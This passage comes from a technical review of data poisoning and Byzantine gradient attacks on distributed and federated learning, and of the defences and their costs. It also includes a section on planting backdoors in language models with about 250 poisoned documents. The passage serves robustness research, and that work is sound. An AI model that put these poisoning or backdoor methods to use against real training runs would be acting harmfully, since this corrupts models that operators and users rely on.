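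The simplest way to poison data is to change labels. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), Biggio and colleagues showed in 2011 that well-chosen label changes could poison support vector machines, even ones trained by a robust method. A support vector machine separates two classes with the widest-margin boundary, and training one is a convex problem.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) went further in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* by calculating where to put a poisoned example:

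1. The attacker copies a training example and gives it the wrong label.
2. It calculates how the trained boundary would shift if the copy moved slightly, and how that shift would change the loss on a separate validation set.
3. It moves the copy in the direction that raises this loss fastest, and repeats.

In tests on pairs of MNIST digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images, a single poisoned example raised the classifier's error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

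The early papers on Byzantine SGD presented it as a continuation of work on data poisoning. In 2018, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault described Byzantine workers as sending poisoned gradients. In 2019, Baruch and colleagues pursued both goals of data poisoning, ruining accuracy and planting backdoors. But the attackers in these papers could act in every round of training, whereas Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's attacker chose its example once, before training.

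### What each attacker controls

Every data poisoning attack is also a gradient attack, because a forger can compute and send the gradient that the poisoned data would produce. It is harder to determine whether every gradient attack can be carried out by poisoning data. The answer depends partly on whether the attacker must choose its data in advance.

| | Data fixed in advance | Data chosen anew each round | Forged gradients |
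|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker chooses | Examples, once | Examples, every round | Any vector, every round |
| Can react to honest workers | No | Yes | Yes |
| An auditor can check | Whether gradients match the original data | Whether gradients match some valid data | Only whether vectors look unusual |

In the one-parameter model with ten workers, nine honest workers send x, and a corrupt worker that trains on the number a sends x − a. The average is x − a/10, so training settles at a/10. With a = 50/9, or about 5.6, it settles at 5/9, where the corrupt worker's gradient is −5. Training settled at the same point when the corrupt worker sent the constant −5.

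No fixed value of a can reproduce the attack in which the worker sent −19x and made training diverge. An attacker who can change a every round can reproduce it by setting a = 20x, since x − 20x = −19x. But if the server rejects values of a outside the range −1 to 1, neither kind of data poisoning can move the resting point by more than 0.1.

Poisoned data can be harder to catch than forged gradients when an auditor asks to see a worker's data. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that a worker with poisoned data can hand over its whole dataset and prove that it did every computation correctly. Where there is no agreed truth, as in content moderation, it can also claim that the data express its honest opinion.

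The audit need not expose private data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) suggests using zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that let a worker show a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. The worker would prove that its inputs lie in an allowed range and that its updates follow from the dataset it committed to at the start. A malicious worker could then still poison its data but could not forge its gradients, which is an improvement only if poisoned data do less harm than forged gradients.

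### An equivalence for convex losses

In one setting, they do not. Farhadkhani and colleagues studied personalised federated learning, in which each user n has its own model θₙ and the server has a global model ρ. Training minimises

Σₙ Lₙ(θₙ) + Σₙ R(ρ, θₙ)

where Lₙ is the user's loss on its own data and R is a penalty that pulls the two models together, much as in *RSA*. The penalty is λ‖ρ − θₙ‖², λ‖ρ − θₙ‖ or a smoothed version of the latter. In each round, the server broadcasts ρ, the users update their own models, and each user sends the gradient of its penalty with respect to ρ. For the squared penalty, that gradient is 2λ(ρ − θₙ).

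According to the theorem, an attacker can bring the global model to a target model z with a convergent sequence of gradients if and only if it can use poisoned data to bring the optimal global model as close to z as it likes. This holds for any z and any data held by the other users.

To get from forged gradients to data, the proof goes through a model attack, in which the attacker submits the same false model in every round:

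1. Suppose the forged gradients converge to a vector v as the global model converges to z. The attacker finds a model θ′ that would exert the same pull at z. For the squared penalty, this means 2λ(z − θ′) = v, so θ′ = z − v/(2λ).
2. If the attacker submits θ′ in every round, all the users' pulls balance at z. Because the losses are convex, a point of balance is a minimum.
3. The attacker draws random inputs and labels them with θ′. If it supplies enough of them, training gives it a personal model close to θ′, and the global model ends up close to z.

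It is easier to show that forged gradients can do the same damage as poisoned data. A user with poisoned data ends up with some personal model, and the attacker could have sent the gradient that model produces directly.

The third step relies on a recovery guarantee, which the paper calls local PAC* learning. A user who supplies enough honest data must end up with a personal model close to the one that generated the data, whatever the other users send. The attacker exploits this guarantee by supplying data like that of an honest user whose model is θ′. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression satisfy the guarantee if each user's loss is summed over their examples rather than averaged, so that more examples give the user's data more weight against the penalty. The theorem sets no limit on how many examples the attacker may need.

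The theorem also leaves out attacks that never settle, including enormous random noise and the reversal that makes training diverge. It doesn't cover ordinary neural networks either, because swapping two hidden units changes a network's parameters without changing its predictions, so no amount of data can identify one true set of parameters. The theory does apply if everyone trains only the last layer and freezes the rest, but the attacker must still be able to generate an input, such as an image, that the frozen layers turn into the vector it wants.

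When its conditions hold, the equivalence means that impossibility results about forged gradients also apply to poisoned data. If F of N users are corrupt, no algorithm can guarantee that the distance between the global model and the average of the honest users' preferred models is less than F/(N − F) times the largest distance between any two of those preferred models. With four corrupt users out of 20, this limit is a quarter of the largest distance, and it applies even if the server can verify every computation.

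### The counter-gradient attack

Farhadkhani and colleagues also designed an attack that needs very little information. To make the server's next step land on a chosen model, the attacker in Blanchard and colleagues' lemma had to know the other workers' current gradients. The counter-gradient attack estimates their sum from the previous round. If the server adds up the gradients and multiplies by a step size η, the sum of the others' gradients in that round was

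ĝ = (ρₜ₋₁ − ρₜ)/η − vₜ₋₁

where vₜ₋₁ is the vector the attacker sent. The attacker then sends

vₜ = (ρₜ − z)/η − ĝ

which would bring the global model exactly to z if the others repeated their gradients. The miss equals η times the change in their sum, so it shrinks as training settles. Suppose the attacker in the ten-worker example wants to move x from 1 to 5 and starts with an estimate of zero. It brings x to 4.91 in one round and to within 0.01 of the target after five.

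Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that, with the squared penalty, the attack always reaches its target if the losses are convex and smooth and the step size is small enough. The unsquared penalty limits each user's gradient to length λ, so the attacker must shorten its vector and may not reach the target. In this respect, the unsquared penalty resembles the geometric median, which also limits each worker's influence.

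An experiment on MNIST tested the attack with ten honest users, who had 6,000 images each, and one attacker. The attacker wanted a model that reads every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2 and so on, with 9 becoming 0. The attack succeeded against the squared penalty but failed against the unsquared one.

They then converted the gradient attack into a data poisoning attack. Random images labelled by θ′ would have worked in theory but might have required far too many examples. The attacker instead used artificial images close to the boundaries between θ′'s classes, because their labels give the most information about where the boundaries lie. With 2,000 such images against 60,000 honest ones, the attack achieved the same complete relabelling.

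The attack needs only a small number of poisoned images because some of their pixel values lie outside the valid range. A version with valid pixels also worked but needed significantly more images. In linear regression, a single poisoned example is enough, but its input must grow in proportion to the number of users and its label in proportion to the square of that number, so a simple outlier check could catch it. The attacker can avoid this by using many examples of ordinary size, but the number required grows with the square of the number of users.

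### The same error floor for both threats

A later result drops the personal models and lets the server use a robust rule. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, asked whether protection against Byzantine workers is excessive if the real threat is bad data. They considered smooth losses that satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, with its constant μ. If f workers train on data that the attacker chose, no method of the usual kind can guarantee a final loss closer to the minimum than a constant times

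(f/n) · G²/μ

where G² measures heterogeneity, as before. The proof again uses two cases that the server cannot tell apart, and the corrupt workers only need misleading data to create them.

Worker momentum with a trimmed mean reaches an error of the same order even if the f workers can send anything. Convergence also takes about as long under either threat when L/μ is bounded by a constant. Assuming that the f workers can only poison their data therefore does little to improve the server's worst-case guarantee. However, the result ignores constant factors, and causing the worst case may be much harder with poisoned data than with forged vectors.

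Farhadkhani and colleagues also considered an attacker who spreads poisoned data across all the workers. If the attacker corrupts a fraction δ of every worker's examples, the error is of order δσ²/μ, where σ² is the variance of gradients from single examples within one worker. If the attacker instead fully corrupts a fraction δ of the workers, the error is of order δG²/μ. The paper concludes that concentrated poison is the stronger threat in practical federated learning, but this follows only if workers differ from one another more than the examples within each worker do.

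### Images that imitate forged gradients

For neural networks, the evidence comes from experiments. Early ones showed that data could imitate a chosen gradient for a narrow purpose. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping (2020) made almost invisible changes to a small fraction of training images so that their gradients pointed in a direction that would make the network misclassify one chosen test image. The attack worked on networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. But it was a targeted integrity attack, and the network still learned its main task.

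*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) describes an attack meant to make a network useless. It uses gradient inversion, a technique that privacy researchers use to reconstruct private training images from the gradients they produced. In every round, the attacker computes a harmful gradient and adjusts the pixels of its poisoned images to bring their average gradient as close as possible to the harmful one. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than a typical network has parameters, so an exact match may not exist.

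The attacker knows the current parameters, the optimiser and the aggregation rule. It does not see the other examples in the batch, so it estimates their gradients from a separate dataset of the same kind. The poisoned images make up 1% to 48% of each batch. Bouaziz and colleagues tested three harmful gradients: one that reverses the update, one perpendicular to it, and a version of the A Little Is Enough attack. They ran each setting four times.

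The reversed and perpendicular gradients did little harm when delivered as poisoned images making up 1% of the batch. A Little Is Enough was much more effective. The table compares its results for a small convolutional network. Percentages are the best validation accuracy during training, and random guessing would give 10%.

| Training method | Poisoned share | Forged gradients | Poisoned images |
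|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with averaging | 1% | 10.2% | Three of four runs diverged |
| SGD with MultiKrum | 5% | 15.0% | Drastic loss of accuracy |
| Adam with averaging | 20% | 10.2% | 62.1% |

Adam, which rescales updates according to the size of recent gradients, is with its variants the usual choice of optimiser for transformers. Without an attack, the network reached 67.1% accuracy in four epochs with Adam. With a fifth of the batch poisoned, it still reached 62.1% but needed 22 epochs. Bouaziz and colleagues say accuracy did not collapse because the rescaling prevents a sudden jump in the parameters. Forged gradients, however, reduced accuracy to chance under Adam with only 1% contamination. Poisoned data also did some damage to a small vision transformer trained with Adam, but with much less success and at higher levels of contamination.

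The result for SGD with averaging is less surprising than the name "A Little Is Enough" suggests. Bouaziz and colleagues let the attacker choose the shift z that moves the server's result furthest. Under averaging, a larger z always moves it further, so the forged vector was probably long and easy to notice. The experiment's new finding is that valid images can produce gradients large enough to make training diverge.

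With MultiKrum, the attack did have to look like honest data. When 1% of the examples were poisoned, the rule kept 92% of the A Little Is Enough images and none of those that imitated a reversed gradient. But the images that got past the filter did not always do much harm. The attack also became weaker when the images had to have valid pixel values, and weaker still when they had to be small changes to real photographs.

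In the experiment by Bouaziz and colleagues, the attacker can read the model's parameters and insert new images in every round. Someone who posts images on a website and waits for a company to collect them can do neither. Bouaziz and colleagues chose this setup so that data poisoning and gradient forging would differ only in what the attacker could send. They did not study attacks with fewer opportunities, leaving those to future work.

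### Changing only the labels

An attacker who cannot alter images may still be able to alter their labels, for example by compromising the software that annotators use. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) assumes that the attacker can access a fraction k of the examples in each round and change the labels of at most a fraction b of those. The attacker sees the model and all the honest data, and chooses new labels in every round.

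In logistic regression with two classes, the gradient from one example is (p − y)x, where x is now the example's input, y is its label (0 or 1) and p is the model's estimated probability that y = 1. Changing the label from 0 to 1 subtracts x from the gradient, and the reverse adds x. To push the average against the honest gradient g, the attacker changes a 0 to a 1 if ⟨g, x⟩ is positive and a 1 to a 0 if it is negative. If the attacker cannot change all of these labels, it changes the ones with the largest |⟨g, x⟩|.

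The paper's first version claimed that a slightly different rule was optimal. That rule selected the examples with the largest ⟨g, x⟩, even if they already had the label 1, so it could waste part of the budget. The revised version ranks examples by how much changing their labels would help the attack. This rule is optimal for a single round of averaging, though not necessarily for a whole run.

In the first version's tests, an attacker with access to less than 25% of the data could keep a two-class model no more accurate than random guessing. The revised version tests all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with logistic regression and a small neural network, and averages six runs. Well-chosen label changes generally did more harm than the same number of random ones. For a given number of changes, access to more of the data helped the attacker more than permission to change a larger share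 of the labels it could reach, because wider access gave it more examples to choose from.

The attack also worked against the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, although El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi had designed it for averaging. With the small neural network, the damage approached that of A Little Is Enough, the forged-gradient attack they used for comparison. Two features of the test probably made the attacks look more alike than they are:

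- The forged values were three standard deviations from the honest mean, and the trimmed mean discarded the top and bottom 10% of values. With 5 or 10 corrupt workers out of 100, the rule would have discarded nearly all the forged values. A smaller shift would have been more dangerous.
- The comparison matched the share of changed labels to the share of corrupt workers. If the label attacker changed only some of the labels it could reach, it had access to more of the data than the gradient attacker did.

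Above 10% corruption, the trimmed mean's guarantee also no longer applied, because it requires the server to discard at least as many values at each end as there are corrupt workers.

With normalised inputs, the attacker's wrong labels produced gradients that were on average only 0.04% to 2.8% longer than the honest ones, so a cap on length would not have separated them. The gap may be larger late in training. If a ten-class model gives the right answer a probability of 90% and divides the rest equally, a wrong label produces a last-layer gradient about 13 times as long as the right label does. The nearly equal lengths suggest that the models in the test were still unsure about most images.

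A limit on length also changes which rule the server should use. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that if the attacker can change only labels and the workers' data differ enough, plain averaging has the best possible error up to a constant factor. Averaging also did best in tests of the mimic attack. An operator who is certain that workers compute their gradients correctly might therefore do better with averaging than with a robust rule.

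### A gap on unseen data

The equal error floors for forged gradients and poisoned data apply to the loss on the honest workers' training data. Boudou and colleagues studied the generalisation error, the difference between that loss and the loss on new data. They bounded it by uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one honest training example can change the trained model's loss on any input. If one example can change the model greatly, a low loss on the training data is weak evidence of a low loss on new data.

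Robust rules can be unstable because they choose between groups of workers. Suppose one of three workers is poisoned and the server averages the two closest gradients. The honest workers send 0 and −1, and the poisoned worker sends 0.99, so the server averages 0 and 0.99 to get 0.495. If a change to one example turns the 0 into −0.01, the closest pair becomes −0.01 and −1, and the result jumps to −0.505. Plain averaging would have changed by only about 0.003.

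Forgers can make this worse because they can react during training. In the construction used by Boudou and colleagues, half the honest workers pull the model one way and half pull it the other. At least a third of all workers are Byzantine, and they send values with the same sign as those of one half but at least twice as large. They choose these values so that the server discards the other half, and the model moves steadily in one direction. If a single honest example changes, the Byzantine workers switch to an enormous value. The server then discards them instead, and the model hardly moves. Poisoned workers cannot make this switch because their data is fixed before training.

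SMEA is a robust rule that, when f of n workers are corrupt, averages the n − f vectors that vary least in any one direction. For convex losses under this rule, the extra instability from data poisoning is of order f/(n − f). The extra instability from a Byzantine attack is at least of order √(f/(n − 2f)) when a third or more of the workers are corrupt. These expressions are 0.5 and 1 with five corrupt workers in 15, and about 0.9 and 2.6 with seven. In larger groups, the ratio between them keeps growing as the corrupt share approaches half.

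Boudou and colleagues simulated their construction with 15 workers, of which one to seven were corrupt. The Byzantine attack gave a larger generalisation error than the worst data poisoning for every number of corrupt workers. They have not proved that the two errors differ in order when fewer than a third of the workers are corrupt, so the gap there could be only a constant factor. The construction also gives each honest worker a single example and uses data chosen to make the rule unstable. It therefore shows that forged gradients can harm generalisation more than poisoned data, but not that the gap is usually this large.

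These results do not contradict the equivalence theorem or the equal error floors. The equivalence theorem compares the models that an attacker can reach with the other users' data held fixed. It does not cover how one changed example would affect the outcome. Boudou and colleagues describe the theorem as applying only to non-robust SGD. This is slightly unfair, because the theorem also covers the unsquared penalty, which limits each user's influence, though it does not cover rules such as SMEA. The work on equal error floors assumes that honest workers draw fresh examples in every round, whereas the stability analysis assumes they reuse a fixed dataset.

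The guarantee of smaller instability under data poisoning also requires the attacker to fix its data in advance. It therefore does not cover the attackers in the image and label experiments, who chose new data in every round. An audit that checks only whether each gradient comes from valid examples would still let attackers adapt their data during training, so the worker must also commit to its dataset before training starts.

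### Why a backdoor needs so little data

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied data poisoning that plants backdoors rather than poisoning that stops convergence. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor, about 250, hardly changed with the size of the model or the dataset. They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made larger datasets harder to poison.

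A model with a backdoor has still converged. It behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, so its loss on ordinary text doesn't reveal the backdoor. Clean training text hardly ever contains the trigger, so it produces almost no gradient against the behaviour that the attacker wants. This probably explains why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data.

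To stop convergence, an attacker has to keep overcoming the honest gradients on the main task as training continues. With 250 poisoned documents in a long run, most batches contain none, and the model learns from those batches as usual. The experiments by Souly and colleagues therefore do not suggest that a few hundred documents could prevent a large language model from training.

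## Who could send corrupt gradients in real training runs, and what does protection cost?

The best-documented corrupt gradients in real training runs come from faulty hardware, not attackers. A company that trains on its own cluster mainly has to worry about defective chips. Federated learning and open-participation projects accept updates from machines the operator does not control, which makes it easier for attackers to send corrupt gradients.

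### Chips that miscalculate

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip computes a wrong result without reporting an error. Error-correcting codes catch most faults in memory, but not faults in arithmetic. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the random bit flips that radiation causes.

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite figures published by Meta and Google. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance and found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one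 every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. Meta's figures work out to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, but they include only faults that interrupted the run.

These faults are hard to find in advance. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared around a year after deployment. Standard synthetic tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, because many faults need particular inputs to trigger them. Some GPUs failed every time engineers replayed the workload that had exposed the fault, while others failed less than once in a million replays.

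In one case, engineers started ten runs from the same saved model on the same cluster. The loss spiked in at least six of them, but not at the same step. A software bug would usually have caused a spike at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and eventually found a defective GPU.

### What hardware faults do to training

Ma and colleagues trained language models on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, and compared them with healthy machines. In their pre-training test, the error in a faulty machine's gradient was at most 5.1% of the true gradient's length. An error this small hardly slows descent, and averaging over many workers would shrink it further. The training loss looked normal, although the parameters gradually drifted away from the healthy machine's.

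Fine-tuning was riskier. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, the loss spiked on several faulty machines. Most of the models recovered, but one spike came near the end of training and left a model with zero accuracy. A fault can therefore cause an error larger than 5.1%.

Large errors usually come from the exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its size. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.001 into about 3.4 × 10³⁵. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits while training small language models. Flips in the backward pass, which computes gradients, sometimes raised the gradient's length from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹, or to infinity.

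The training setup clipped gradients to a maximum norm of 1, as many language-model runs do. In a distributed run, this would not stop one enormous gradient from determining the direction of the combined update. Altenbernd and colleagues instead checked for suspicious updates and recomputed the latest step when they found one.

Altenbernd and colleagues saw little lasting harm from faults in the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that forward-pass faults in the queries and keys, the vectors that determine which earlier words the model attends to, barely changed the loss at first but caused the largest differences at the end of training. The two results are compatible because Xia and colleagues could detect much smaller effects. Their fault-free runs differed by less than 0.0005 in final loss, compared with a variation of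 0.006 for Altenbernd and colleagues.

### Checking the computation instead of the gradient

An operator who owns the cluster can detect these faults without a robust rule. If the software is deterministic, two healthy GPUs given the same inputs produce identical numbers, so any mismatch proves that something went wrong. A robust rule provides much weaker evidence, since it tests only whether a gradient is unusual.

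Lei and colleagues' system, AEGIS, runs quick checks during training and repeats suspicious computations when a GPU would otherwise be idle. It slowed training by only 0.86% on about 10,000 GPUs. Most of the incidents it detected had not triggered the usual alarms for infinite and undefined values, and after its deployment other methods found only one more incident.

Xia and colleagues compute the queries and keys twice. For other forward computations, they compare the growth of each worker's internal signals with the median for the other workers, and rerun the step if one worker stands out. This applies the idea behind the coordinate-wise median to finding a faulty worker instead of combining gradients. In the backward pass, they multiply the loss by a power of two so that more exponent bits are already 1. A bit flip then tends to shrink a number instead of enlarging it, which does much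 less harm. The method increased the running time of two small language models by 1.65% to 6.76%.

These checks would not reliably stop an intruder, who could disable them on a compromised machine or falsify their reports. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a "shadow" worker, which could work better. In each round, it repeats another worker's computation and compares the gradients. With 100 workers, this adds about 1% to the computation. If the shadow chooses its target at random, it has an even chance of catching a worker that sends corrupt gradients every round within 69 rounds, but a 99% chance of missing one that does so only once. Under plain averaging, a single corrupt gradient is enough to overwrite the model, so spot checks against attackers need a second defence that limits the damage from any one round.

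### How many phones could an attacker control?

In federated learning on phones, an attacker can run modified software on its own devices, but millions of honest devices may outnumber them. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that researchers had greatly exaggerated the share of devices an attacker could control. They put the realistic limit at about 0.1% of devices for poisoned data and 0.01% for forged updates, which require deeper access to the device. At these shares, simple defences such as capping the length of updates were enough to protect accuracy.

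The error floor for capped gradients, about fσ/(n − f), supports this conclusion. If 20% of workers are corrupt, the floor is 0.25σ, but at 0.1% it is 0.001σ. Most experiments in earlier sections had 10% to nearly 50% of workers corrupt, so we can learn little from them about a well-run system with millions of phones.

Averaging is worth protecting even when only a small share of phones is corrupt. If the server draws 1,000 phones per round and 0.01% of all phones are corrupt, about one round in ten includes at least one corrupt phone. In any of those rounds, a corrupt phone could ruin the model by sending a single very long vector.

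The main reply is *MPAF* (2022), in which Cao and Gong accepted that an attacker is unlikely to take over a large share of genuine devices but pointed out that it could register fake ones. Their attack pulled the model towards a poor one chosen by the attacker and reduced accuracy significantly even when the server capped the length of updates. The share of devices an attacker could realistically control therefore depends on how well the operator can stop one person from registering thousands of fake ones.

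The argument is also weaker for small federations and targeted attacks. If 20 hospitals train a model together, an intruder at one of them controls 5% of the workers. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks that reduce overall accuracy, so their results do not rule out backdoors, which can succeed with far less influence over training.

### Strangers who contribute to a language model

Some projects let anyone help train a language model over the internet. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that pays participants for useful updates through the Bittensor blockchain. The project trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model without central registration or approval of participants. Its developers believe this was the first language model pre-training run that anyone could join.

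Later projects are much larger. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens while participants joined and left freely. The model performed about as well as centrally trained models of similar scale. These runs show that open participation can produce working models, but they are weak evidence that such training can resist sabotage unless someone seriously tried to disrupt them.

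In both projects, participants send pseudo-gradients, the total changes to their copies of the model after a period of local training. A server could apply a robust rule to these vectors, but every such rule needs a majority of participants to be honest. The server can't establish that by counting accounts if one person can open many.

Gauntlet evaluates and compares the contributions themselves. One way to do this is to apply an update to a copy of the model and measure whether the loss falls on data the server trusts. This check would reject the attacks on plain averaging from section 2. In the one-parameter model at x = 1, an honest update cuts the loss from 0.5 to about 0.41, while an update based on −19x raises it to about 4.2.

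A server that can test updates on trusted data does not need an honest majority of workers, because it has independent evidence about which updates are useful. In *Zeno* (2019), Xie, Koyejo and Gupta ranked updates by their estimated effect on the loss, penalizing larger updates. They proved that SGD could converge even if only one worker was honest. This guarantee depends on the server having suitable data, and it does not automatically extend to a payment system that uses similar tests.

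Loss tests can also miss backdoors, and a slightly harmful update may be hard to distinguish from a useful one on a small sample. Participants who want payment have more reason to avoid work than to sabotage the model. One who copies someone else's update would pass a loss test, since the copied update is useful. If many accounts do this, the result is the mimic attack, though the motive is payment.

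*Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day run in which 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer GPUs, and a small group of nodes run by the operators trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model. The system divides the model among participants, so no one has all its parameters. This protects the model from theft but complicates the usual defences, because a participant no longer sends a complete gradient. A participant that passes false intermediate results to the next can cause an honest machine to compute a corrupt gradient. The defence must therefore also check the results passed between participants, or compare several machines that hold the same part of the model.

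### The price of a robust rule

In 2019, Damaskinos and colleagues used AGGREGATHOR to measure the overhead of robust rules with no attack under way. Compared with ordinary TensorFlow, it was 19% for MultiKrum and 43% for Bulyan. The table compares these figures with the overhead of the hardware checks and of DRACO's repeated computation.

| Protection | Extra cost | Works against a malicious worker? |
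|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 0.86% of running time | Not designed to |
| TrainSDC | 1.65–6.76% of running time | Not designed to |
| MultiKrum (2019) | 19% overhead | Yes, within its limits |
| Bulyan (2019) | 43% overhead | Yes, if fewer than a quarter are corrupt |
| DRACO, four corrupt workers | 800% more gradient computation | Yes |

The 2019 percentages are a poor guide to the overhead for large language models, because it depends on how long the workers take to compute their gradients. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 125 workers, each of which may be a group of many GPUs, Krum's pairwise distances take about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per round. Training on a batch of a million tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. Krum would therefore add about 0.4% to the arithmetic.

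Moving the gradients is a bigger problem. At two bytes per parameter, each gradient takes 16 gigabytes, so a central server would have to receive 2 terabytes per round. Large clusters avoid this bottleneck by having the machines add up gradients among themselves. They could compute a coordinate-wise median in a similar way, with each worker collecting all 125 gradient values for each parameter in its own slice of the model. The total traffic would be about the same as for averaging, but a corrupt worker could falsify the result for its slice, so the operator would still need trusted machines to do the aggregation.

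A robust rule can save time. Damaskinos and colleagues sent gradients over a fast network protocol that does not resend lost data, and let the robust rule treat the damaged gradients as corrupt. On a congested network, this made training six times faster than with ordinary TensorFlow. The guarantee holds only if no more than f connections are unreliable, and any workers an attacker controls count toward the same limit.

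Robust rules also waste some of the honest workers' computation. Suppose the server prepares for four corrupt workers out of 20, but all 20 are honest and their gradients have independent Gaussian noise. Compared with averaging, the variance of the update is about 14% higher with the trimmed mean, 25% higher with MultiKrum at m = 16 and roughly 50% higher with the coordinate-wise median. When noise limits progress, 25% more variance requires about 25% more computation to reach the same accuracy. Momentum and larger batches reduce the noise but do not recover the information the rule discards.

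### Why encryption gets in the way

Because gradients can reveal private data, many federated systems use secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only the sum of the participants' vectors. Suppose one participant has the value 3 and another has 5. They agree on a random number, say 50, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The server receives 53 and −45, neither of which reveals the original value, but their sum is still 8.

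Secure aggregation undermines robust rules because they have to compare individual vectors. If the server sees only the encrypted vectors' sum, the lemma on linear rules applies again, and the server can't detect the attack from the corrupt vector's length.

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) reviews several partial solutions. Some systems make each participant prove that its hidden vector passes a validity check, such as a limit on length. This may be enough when very few participants are corrupt. Krum needs only the distances between vectors, so the BREA system computes these under encryption and shows them to the server. The server never sees the gradients, but the distances still reveal something about them.

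Another system, SHARE, uses a form of bucketing in which the server sees only the bucket averages. With 1,000 participants in buckets of ten, a median of the 100 averages can tolerate up to 49 corrupt participants, even if each is in a different bucket. That is 4.9% of the total, far above the shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones. But the average of ten participants' gradients reveals more about each participant than the sum of a thousand does.

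### Why privacy noise helps the attacker

Encryption does not hide what the trained model reveals about its data. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise, so that including or excluding one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of about e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

Participants who do not trust the server can add noise to their gradients before sending them. Noise with standard deviation p in each of d coordinates increases the variance among honest vectors from σ² to σ² + dp², and the error floor of a robust rule rises in proportion. With a million parameters, even p = 0.01 gives a noise vector of length 10. If honest gradients have a length of at most 1, the noise is at least ten times as long as the gradient, which is more than enough for a single corrupt worker to defeat Krum.

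Adding noise once, after aggregation, distorts the average much less than having each participant add it. If each of n participants adds noise of size p, the average contains noise of size p/√n. If a trusted party adds the same amount once to the sum, the average contains only p/n, which is a hundred times less with 10,000 participants. It is difficult to do this without trusting anyone to see the individual gradients.

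Giskard does it by finding the coordinate-wise median through a series of counts:

1. For each parameter, the participants receive a threshold, initially the middle of the allowed range. Each answers 1 if its value is at or below the threshold and 0 if it is above.
2. Each participant splits its answers into encrypted shares for a small committee. The committee checks that every answer is 0 or 1 without learning which, and adds them up.
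3. A tree of committees combines the totals. The last committee adds privacy noise and reveals only the noisy count.
4. If more than half the values are at or below the threshold, the search continues in the lower half of the range. Otherwise, it continues in the upper half.

Ten rounds of questions narrow the range from −1 to 1 to a width of about 0.002. A corrupt participant can change each count by at most one, however extreme its value. The protocol requires that more than three quarters of participants be honest.

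Touat and colleagues simulated training on handwritten characters with 11,850 participants, 24% of them corrupt. Under inner product manipulation with ε = 100, Giskard reached 63.1% accuracy. When participants added their own noise, accuracy was 16.0% with a filtering rule and 10% with the median. But ε = 100 allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 10⁴³, so it offers almost no formal privacy. At ε = 10, Giskard reached about 91% when the corrupt participants reversed their gradients.

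Giskard still has the weaknesses of a median. In a CIFAR-10 test without privacy noise, 25 of 100 participants were corrupt and the honest ones held moderately different data. When the corrupt participants used inner product manipulation, accuracy was 21% with Giskard's median and 59% with the filtering rule, which is too demanding to run under encryption.

The main obstacle to using Giskard in practice is the amount of data participants must send and receive. Touat and colleagues calculated that with a tenth of participants corrupt, the busiest participant would have to send and receive 392 gigabytes in a network of 1,000, and 1.99 terabytes in a network of a million. That is only about five times as much data for a network a thousand times larger, and far less than rival designs need. But these figures are for the median of just one number from each participant, and the traffic grows in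 proportion to the number of parameters. With a million participants, the busiest one would have to send and receive about 2,000 terabytes per round even for a model with 1,000 parameters. The accuracy tests avoided this traffic by running the calculation without encryption.
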